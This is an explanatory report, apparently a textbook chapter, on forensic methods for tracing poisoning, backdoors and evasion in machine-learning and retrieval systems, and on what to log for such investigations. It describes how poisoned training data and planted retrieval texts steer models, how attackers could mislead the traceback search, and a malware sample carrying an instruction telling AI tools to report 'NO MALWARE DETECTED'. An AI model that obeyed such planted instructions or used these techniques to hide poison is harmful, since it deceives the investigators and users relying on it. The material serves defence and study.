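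Language models add another difficulty because many of them generate text partly at random. Suppose the insurer's language model wrongly approves a claim on 5% of runs. Twenty replays then have about a 36% chance of producing no wrong approvals, so Tracy needs to run the claim many times on each version and compare the rates of wrong approval.

An investigator who replays a suspected attack may not be repeating the original event. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the result of a replay can depend on the model version, the preprocessing, the random seed and other settings, the retrieved documents, the state of any tools, and which of several models the provider sent the request to. A failed replay may mean only that one of these conditions has changed.

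### From a wrong output to the training data

To use the retraining test, an investigator needs a suspect batch. Tracy could try every upload in turn because her classifier takes almost no time to train, but testing every possible subset is infeasible for a large network with millions of training examples.

Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of removing one example without retraining. If z is the example and n the number of examples, the new parameters are approximately

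θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. In the poisoned table, the centre of the genuine claims is 3, n is 100 and H is simply 2. A planted claim that scores 12 has a gradient of −2 × (12 − 3) = −18. Removing it should therefore move the centre by −18/(2 × 100) = −0.09 and the cut-off from 5.5 to 5.455, which is almost exactly what retraining gives.

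The estimate is accurate, but the classifier still approves the claim at 5.3. Tracy would have to remove five of the ten planted claims before the classifier refused it. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) attribute the poor results they got from influence functions on neural networks to this group effect. On a small image dataset, the method had less than 69% precision and recall at finding the planted pictures. On a larger one, it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. *Delta-Influence* (2024) proposes an improved version of influence functions for finding a set of examples whose removal would neutralise the attack.

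Shan and colleagues instead search for groups. They start with the wrong output and the input that caused it, then proceed as follows:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient that would push the model towards having no opinion about it, meaning equal probabilities for every class. Examples that affect the model in similar ways have similar gradients.
2. Use the gradients to split the examples into two clusters.
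3. Make the model "forget" one cluster by fine-tuning it to have no opinion about those examples while keeping its answers on the rest.
4. Measure the loss for the attacker's chosen answer. If it hasn't risen, the cluster is innocent, so discard it and split the remaining examples again.
5. Stop when no more examples can be discarded.

The fourth step relies on the effect Tracy saw in her control. Removing ten honest claims made the planted ones a larger share of the table and raised the cut-off further, so the claim at 5.3 became even safer. In one image experiment, the loss for the attacker's answer started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

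The method was tested on six poisoning attacks against image and malware classifiers, in nine combinations of attack and dataset. Precision ranged from 98.4% to 99.8% and recall from 96.8% to 99.9%. The average search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. In an attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, the planted photographs that the method missed had contributed little to the attack. Leaving them out of training lowered its success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of planted photographs chosen at random.

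The same procedure can help distinguish poisoning from evasion. If forgetting either of the first two clusters disrupts the wrong answer, Shan and colleagues conclude that poisoning wasn't the cause. They reason that evasion and ordinary errors depend on fine details of the trained network, which change when it forgets any large part of its data. They tested the procedure on 2,000 evasion attempts and 500 ordinary errors, and it classified none of them as poisoning.

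The rule wouldn't work on a model as stable as Tracy's. If she removed half of her honest genuine claims at random, the cut-off would stay near 5.0 and the altered claim at 4.9 would still get through, so she would keep looking for poison if she followed the rule. All four evasion attacks in the test used inputs crafted specifically for the network under investigation. An input designed to fool many networks might still fool the network after the forgetting step.

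### How an attacker could mislead the search

The method requires the complete training data, the model, the training program and the exact input and output. It also assumes that the attacker controlled no more than half of the data and never changed the parameters directly. Tracy could use it if she had trained a neural network on the insurer's own claims, but not to trace a backdoor in a language model she had downloaded.

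Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. In one test, they added harmless "helper" examples between the clean and poisoned clusters. With 10,000 helpers, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but hiding the poison also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21.0%. They state in their overview that no countermeasure lowered precision or recall by as much as 4%, which doesn't fit these figures. At 94.1% precision, about one in seventeen of the examples the method flags is not poisoned. That may be good enough for cleaning a dataset, but it is weak evidence for accusing a supplier.

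More worryingly, an attacker might plant a "false flag" by crafting an input so that the search blames someone else's data. Shan and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult and leave it for later research. They say nobody should assign blame without reliable provenance and a person to check the result.

In federated learning, the suspects are the participants who send updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing an attack to the participants responsible.

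Finding the planted records doesn't remove their effect. Unlearning methods try to make a model forget examples without retraining it from scratch. *Potion* (2024) describes an earlier benchmark in which two leading methods failed to remove poison. A third method had some success but badly damaged the model. The forgetting step used by Shan and colleagues is less demanding, since it only has to show which cluster matters and nobody will deploy the resulting model.

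### From a wrong answer to a document

If the insurer's language model read a false policy page, Tracy can remove the page from the retrieval store and ask the question again. This serves the same purpose as retraining but takes much less computation. Finding the page is harder, since a store may contain millions of texts.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) gives the example of a system that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI because an attacker has planted texts that say so. A user reports the question and the wrong answer, and the operator has to work out which texts caused the error.

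*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for finding the planted texts behind a reported answer. It retrieves the five texts most relevant to the reported question, since a planted text has to rank highly to have any effect. It then asks a language model whether each text is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. RAGForensics removes every text that gets a "yes" and retrieves replacements until it has five that pass.

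In tests of three attacks on three collections of questions, the method classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. When the planted texts also contained misleading statements, such as a claim that the text would lead to the correct answer, the worst miss rate rose only to 4.7%.

An operator can check for ordinary errors by removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, the model itself is probably mistaken. The check is less helpful when an honest page is out of date, because removing that page would also correct the answer and make the page look planted.

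RAGForensics also depends on truthful reports. Suppose the language model correctly refuses a claim, and the claimant reports the refusal as an error. The genuine policy page supports the refusal, so RAGForensics could flag that page for removal. Someone at the insurer needs to confirm that the answer was wrong before starting the search. Even with truthful reports, RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim for random wrong answers, because the reported answer is then little help in deciding which texts to suspect.

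*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that doesn't require the investigator to know the wrong answer in advance. The paper reports better detection than RAGForensics in less time per question, though TRACE's developers tested both methods themselves.

A planted text may also be one false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate page. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a system for finding the exact passage. The system saves the text the language model received, and after a reported error it masks suspicious passages and replays the question to see whether the error disappears. The operator can then remove one sentence and keep the rest of the page. The method works with models whose parameters are secret, but it needs the exact retrieved text. If nobody saved that text and the store has since changed,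 the planted passage may no longer be available to test.

Masking can also mislead if two planted sentences can each cause the error, because the error remains when only one is hidden. An investigator would have to mask both together. Cui and Liu tested their system on two collections of questions, five kinds of attack and six language models. They claim the best overall trade-off between finding the right passage and blaming too much of the surrounding text, but only within their own benchmark.

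### What the investigator can reach

Most of these methods assume that the investigator owns the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that any investigation should start from what the investigator can access, and they borrow security researchers' terms for attackers. A white-box investigator has the model's parameters, training data and training process. A grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and settings of a deployed system, but not the model. A black-box investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour.

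Real cases often fall between these categories, as a downloaded model does. What Tracy can test depends on how the insurer got the model:

| Test | Model the insurer trained | Model it downloaded | Model on a provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with its source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay on the deployed version | Yes | Yes | Only while the provider still runs it |
| Replay on a trusted version | If it kept one | If it has a clean copy | If the provider still offers one |
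| Verify hashes | Model and dataset | Model file and its own data | Its own data only |
| Retrain without a suspect batch | Yes | Only for data it added itself | Not without the provider's help |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent a case to show how access limits what an investigator can conclude. In it, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm, which has grey-box access, finds that a suspicious document in the retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence. A regulator has only black-box access, and the provider has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly,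 but can't tell whether the cause was the model or its input.

The confidence levels in this story don't come from measurements. White-box access doesn't guarantee a reliable answer either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that techniques such as influence functions are approximate, and that investigators should treat the results as indications rather than proof.

The advice to grade each finding separately is still useful. If Tracy's tests point to the poisoned table, she can say with near certainty that the earlier model would have refused the claim, and with good evidence that ten records from one upload moved the cut-off. Her tests don't show whether the supplier planted those records.

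### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the evidence that will vanish soonest before they turn to anything else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the most short-lived evidence to the most stable:

1. The memory of the processor that runs the model
2. The complete input given to the model, including instructions and retrieved text
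3. Network traffic and calls to tools while they are under way
4. The working memory of the surrounding software
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The retrieval store
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory
8. The model's parameters and checkpoints
9. The training data and the history of how the model was made

The evidence that can best explain an incident is often the hardest for the victim to get. Training data last for years but usually stay with the original developer, so a company that finds a backdoor in someone else's model may never see the records that caused it.

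This applies mainly to poisoning and to questions about a model's origin. Evasion is difficult to prove because the most important evidence is the crafted input itself, which is usually lost after the request unless someone saves it. Poisoning in someone else's model is also difficult to prove, because another company holds the evidence.

A provider can also change or withdraw a model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version, settings and retrieved documents produced a given output. Without it, a regulator who tests the provider's current model can't be sure that this model caused the harm. They call their procedure a first scaffold and acknowledge that nobody has evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

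### Questions that still lack a method

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, asked which parts of such an investigation existing techniques can handle. They listed the traces an AI system leaves, such as contracts, access logs and training checkpoints, and grouped them by seven stages of the system's life. They then paired these traces with questions an investigator might ask, and judged whether investigators could answer each question with established techniques, would have to adapt them, or would need new ones.

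| Question | Techniques for analysing the evidence |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Established |
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Established |
| When did the abnormal behaviour first occur? | Established |
| What did the AI system do? | Established |
| What state were the data in when the developer acquired them? | Need adapting |
| How did the data change during preparation? | Need adapting for most traces; new for some |
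| What effect would the data have on the model? | New |
| Which input caused the system's action? | New |

The last two questions matter most for telling poisoning from evasion. Staeves and colleagues say they know of no forensic technique that can predict how a given part of the training process will affect the finished model. That seems hard to reconcile with the success of Shan and colleagues, whose work they don't cite. The two tasks differ somewhat, because tracing one known error backwards is easier than predicting everything a dataset will do to a model. A method that works on benchmark attacks is also a long way from one whose error rate an expert could defend in court. Even so, "new techniques required" probably understates what an investigator with full access can already do.

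They advise starting with ordinary records, such as version histories, audit results and test reports, and examining the model last. Tracy could follow most of this advice. A version history might show that the cut-off moved the day a new table arrived, which would tell her what to test before she tried any complicated method. But she should replay the claim early, because a replay requires no understanding of the model's internals and the deployed version may soon change.

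Staeves and colleagues checked their list against the official US investigation of a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars. The list covered all 30 AI-related traces they found in the case files, and most of these traces were company policies and procedures. The crash involved no poisoned data or crafted input, so this check didn't test whether the list would help an investigator tell those two attacks apart.

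## What should be logged, and why must the log keep these attacks apart?

To compare a disputed claim with the clinic's record, Tracy needs the claim exactly as the insurer received it. To replay the claim, she also needs the model that decided it. To retrain without a suspect upload, she needs the training table and a list of who supplied each record. The insurer has to save all of this before anyone suspects an attack.

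Software logs are often inadequate for diagnosing even ordinary faults. Bhuiyan and Rahman cite work by Yuan and colleagues, who examined 250 failures in five widely used systems and could not diagnose 57% of them from the existing logs. A learning system also has training data and parameters to track.

### Each attack leaves its evidence in a different place

These attacks leave evidence in different places. If a claimant edits a claim, the evidence is in the record of the inference request for that claim. Evidence of ten claims planted in the training table is in the record of an upload that may have happened months before the wrong payment. For a rigged model, it is in the record of the download. An image that crashes a decoder leaves an error report and perhaps no output.

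MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes a poisoning case in which the intake records mattered. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived through a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time, and all had the same compile time. Someone had used a tool to turn one file into many variants, some of which could not run. A log of a malware detector's later decisions would not have contained the submission or compile times.

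MITRE divides its recommended defences in a similar way. "AI Telemetry Logging" covers the inputs and outputs of deployed models. Keeping a history of each dataset and checking the hashes of model files are two other measures. If Tracy's insurer adopted only the telemetry measure, it would log every claim in full but not the upload that moved the cut-off.

### The wrong repair can look like the right one

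Suppose a poisoned training table has raised the cut-off from 5.0 to 5.5, but Tracy concludes that the claimant edited the claim. She recovers the money and blocks the claimant. The insurer keeps paying every other false claim that scores between 5.0 and 5.5.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. This time the table is clean, with 90 honest genuine claims that average 2, and the claimant has edited a false claim from 5.3 down to 4.9. Tracy suspects poisoning and removes the ten genuine claims with the highest scores, which average 4. The centre of the genuine claims falls to

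(90 × 2 − 10 × 4) / 80 = 1.75

and the cut-off falls to (1.75 + 8)/2 = 4.875. The retrained classifier refuses the claim at 4.9, so the repair seems to have worked. But the claimant needs only one more small edit to get through again, and the insurer now refuses honest patients whose claims score between 4.875 and 5.0.

A control wouldn't reveal the mistake. If Tracy removed ten typical claims instead of the ten high-scoring ones, the cut-off would stay near 5.0 and the false claim would still pass, as she would expect if the high-scoring claims were poison. She needs the clinic's record, which scores 5.3, and a log entry proving that the insurer received a claim that scored 4.9.

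### What to record for each event

The table lists useful fields for four kinds of event. Every entry also needs its own identifier and a time with a time zone.

| Field | Inference request | Intake of training data | Loading of a model | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | User account and network address; addresses of any retrieved documents | Web address or upload account, and the supplier | Web address or internal server, and the publisher | Source of the input that the program was handling |
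| Hash | The input as received, and the numbers the model was given | The whole file and each record | Every file loaded, including settings and chat templates | The input that the program was handling |
| Version | Model and surrounding code | Dataset and import code | Model, file format and loading library | The program or library that failed |
| Preprocessing settings | Scaling, number format and scoring rules | Cleaning, filtering and labelling rules | Settings that the model expects | Decoder settings and number types |
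| Purpose | Inference | Training, testing or retrieval store | Inference or further training | Purpose of the interrupted task |
| Result | Score, output and action taken | Records accepted and rejected | Results of signature check and scan | Error type and place in the code |
| Links | The model-loading entry; any retrieved documents | The training runs that used the data; the original request, if the data came from one | The training run that produced the model, or the download | The request, intake or loading entry it interrupted |

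An inference entry needs hashes of the input before and after preprocessing because an attacker can exploit that step, as image-scaling attacks do. With both hashes, an investigator can rerun the preprocessing and check that it gives the same result as on the day of the incident.

The log should include each package's version because the code can change while the name stays the same. MITRE describes an attacker who published a package called `postmark-mcp`, which let AI agents send email through the Postmark service. The early versions were harmless, but after the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that secretly copied every email to an outside address. A company that had logged only the package's name could not tell from the log whether it had run the malicious version.

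The links let Tracy work backwards from a payment. Suppose request R-812 led to payment of a false claim. Its entry points to the model-loading entry M-7, which points to training run T-3. That run used upload D-2, which contains ten claims from an outside account. She can then follow the links forwards to find every model that learned from D-2 and every payment those models approved. Without the links, she would have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several models and training runs overlap.

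### Should an entry name the attack?

Bhuiyan and Rahman recommend that developers record the name of the attack, the time, the verb and object of the call, and the file name. Their example adds such an entry to Tracy's import function, where `read_csv()` opens a table of bills. The entry has no hash, version, purpose or link.

Naming the attack in the log helps data scientists who may know little about security, the readers Bhuiyan and Rahman wrote for, understand why an entry is there. It also makes the log easy to search, because someone worried about poisoning can look for that word and find every file that might have carried it. And it requires no later analysis, which a small company may never do.

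But when the program opens the file, nobody knows whether there is an attack. The program prints the same name for an honest table and a poisoned one, so the name is no evidence either way. In terms of probability,

odds of an attack after reading the entry = odds before × P(entry given an attack) / P(entry given no attack)

Both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay the same. If the program reads 50 files a day, the log will contain 18,250 entries a year that mention data poisoning, even if nobody attacks the insurer. A monitoring tool that searches for attack names would raise an alarm for each one.

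Classifying calls by function name can also misidentify which attack is possible. Tracy's program might call `read_csv()` in the morning to load old claims for training and in the afternoon to load new claims for a decision. The afternoon file can't poison the model, because the model isn't learning from it, but the file could contain an edited claim. Bhuiyan and Rahman's list has similar conflicts. It puts `get_tensor()` under model stealing but `interpreter.get_tensor()` under label perturbation, and it puts `open()`, which Python programs use for all kinds of files, under data poisoning.

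The alternative is to record a neutral event and classify it later. The entry for the morning file would give its source, hash and version, the purpose "training" and the number of the training run. The program that calls `read_csv()` has to supply the purpose, because the function doesn't receive it. If Tracy later finds evidence against the file, she adds a separate record such as "suspected data poisoning, medium confidence", with links to the upload and her test results. She can withdraw that judgement, or relabel it when a taxonomy's terms change, without editing the original entry.

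OWASP's monitoring guidance recommends classification at this later stage, with the system assigning a possible incident type and a confidence or severity level when it detects something suspicious. This approach also has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the detection rules and review the alerts, and each neutral entry needs more fields than Bhuiyan and Rahman's. If the developer forgets to log the hash, later analysis can't supply it.

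Neutral entries are better for the log itself. The attack names are still useful for teaching, so developers can put them in a comment beside the code or in a guide that lists which attacks each kind of event can help investigate.

Attack names are also useful for testing a log. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and his colleagues at Microsoft advised developers to carry out the attacks they fear most on their own systems and check that they can trace the resulting log events back to the attack. Tracy could plant ten marked claims in a copy of her table, train a test model and see whether a colleague can find the upload from the log alone.

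Few companies were ready for this at the time. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, and 22 of the 25 that answered the question said they lacked the right tools to secure their learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its table.) Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples. The sample was small and mostly from security-sensitive fields, so the figures are useful mainly as history.

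### How much storage does this take?

The storage needed for complete inputs is

requests per day × size of each request × days kept

A million requests a day at 2 KB each take up 2 GB a day, or 360 GB in 180 days, which would fit on a single ordinary disk. The same number of pictures at 2 MB each would need 360 TB over the same period.

A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so storing only hashes would reduce the total to about 5.8 GB, whatever the size of the inputs. But a hash can only confirm that a copy from somewhere else matches the original, so replaying an input requires that copy. Hashes may be enough for Tracy, because the insurer already archives its claims and the log can store a pointer to each claim along with its hash. A company that deletes its inputs after answering them has no copy to replay.

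Keeping a random sample is cheaper still, but its value depends on the attack. If the insurer keeps 1% of requests in full, the chance of catching at least one request from an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

An attacker who prepares an input on another model and submits it once has a 99% chance of leaving no copy in the log, as does someone who triggers a backdoor once. The insurer would do better to keep every claim that leads to a large payment, because those are the decisions it is most likely to investigate.

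Training data can take less space to store than inference requests, even when kept for much longer. A table of a million records at 2 KB each takes 2 GB, so monthly copies for five years take 120 GB, a third of the space needed for six months of requests. For a dataset of 400 million web images, the hashes alone take 12.8 GB.

Logging takes up storage, and in a survey that Bhuiyan and Rahman cite, 44 of 66 developers said that it also directly affects processor speed and memory use. How often each log statement runs probably matters more than how many there are. The GitHub projects that Bhuiyan and Rahman scanned had a median of 1.28 relevant calls per thousand lines of code, but a training program that reads a million pictures 50 times and logs each read writes 50 million entries. One entry for the training run, with a list of the files' hashes, holds nearly the same evidence.

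### Private and dishonest logs

A complete record of insurance claims contains patients' medical histories, so it needs the same protection as the claims themselves, and probably fewer people should have access to it. Error messages need particular care because a program that rejects a malformed claim may copy the patient's details into a log that many engineers can read. The log entry can identify the claim by its number and hash instead.

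Hashing a private value doesn't make it anonymous. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone with a hashed date can hash every possible date and find the match almost instantly. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret, as long as the insurer stores the secret separately from the log.

An attacker who gets into the system may try to delete or change the entries that would reveal the attack. One defence is to chain the entries together. Each new entry gets a code

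cₜ = H(entryₜ, cₜ₋₁)

where H is a hash function and cₜ₋₁ is the code of the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes its code and all the codes after it. An attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain, so the insurer should regularly send the latest code to a separate organisation. OWASP recommends signing each entry and getting an independent timestamp, so that even the holder of the signing key can't backdate it.

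OWASP also advises signing the input, model version and settings together with the output. Because a language model's answers can vary, a signature on the answer alone proves little about how the system produced it. Even a signature covering all four shows only that nobody has changed the entry since the system signed it. If an intruder has altered the program that writes the log, any false entries it writes will still have valid signatures.

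Some of the text in a log comes from the attacker. MITRE describes a malware prototype called Skynet that contained an instruction for AI tools to report "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Researchers at the security company Check Point found that it didn't work on the models they tried, but a better-written instruction might. An AI tool that helps Tracy read the logs should therefore have no permission to change them. OWASP also warns that attackers can target automated defenders.

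### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as credit and insurance, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun explain, the records must be detailed enough to identify risks and reconstruct how the system functioned. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep any logs under its control. Article 26 sets a similar duty for the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

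Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require the logs to be kept for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. OWASP cites Article 12 as an example of a rule that expects records over several years, but that article sets no retention period. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. That documentation must describe the training data and where it came from, but the description might not include the upload of ten particular claims.

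These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for high-risk systems on the Act's Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain all four of these articles. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

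The delay is partly because the technical standards are late, as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges. Two of the missing standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. In June 2026, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached its final draft, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still at the stage where national bodies comment.

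The Act might not apply to Tracy's classifier. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, but her insurer operates in the United States. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for health insurance but doesn't mention deciding claims, so even a European insurer with the same software would need legal advice on whether the logging rules apply.

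### Would six months outlast a dormant backdoor?

Keeping log entries for six months may be enough to investigate an edited claim. Tracy's company noticed its wrong approvals within three months of the launch, when the entries for those claims would still have existed.

A backdoor can stay inactive much longer, because it has no effect until someone uses the trigger. Suppose an attacker uploads poisoned records on 1 January 2028, the insurer deploys the resulting model on 1 March, and the attacker first uses the trigger on 1 October. If the insurer deletes every log entry after six months, the upload entry disappears on 1 July and the model-loading entry on 1 September. On 1 October the log will record the claim with the trigger in full, but the links in that record will point to deleted entries.

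There seem to be no published figures on how long attackers leave backdoors in models before using them. MITRE's entry on SesameOp, spying software, describes an intruder who had been on the victim's system for several months before investigators found the software. SesameOp was a backdoor in a computer, not in a model's parameters, so it is weak evidence of how long a poisoned model's backdoor might go unused, but it shows that attackers are sometimes willing to stay hidden for months.

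The retention period for training and model-loading entries should therefore start when the insurer retires the model, not when it writes the entry. If the model stays in use until 1 March 2030 and the insurer keeps inference requests for six months, it should keep the upload entry and the training table until at least 1 September 2030, which is 32 months after the upload. If it has used the model as the starting point for another one, the period should start when it retires the last model in that line. If a dispute begins before the period ends, the insurer should suspend deletion, which OWASP calls a forensic hold, until the investigation is over.
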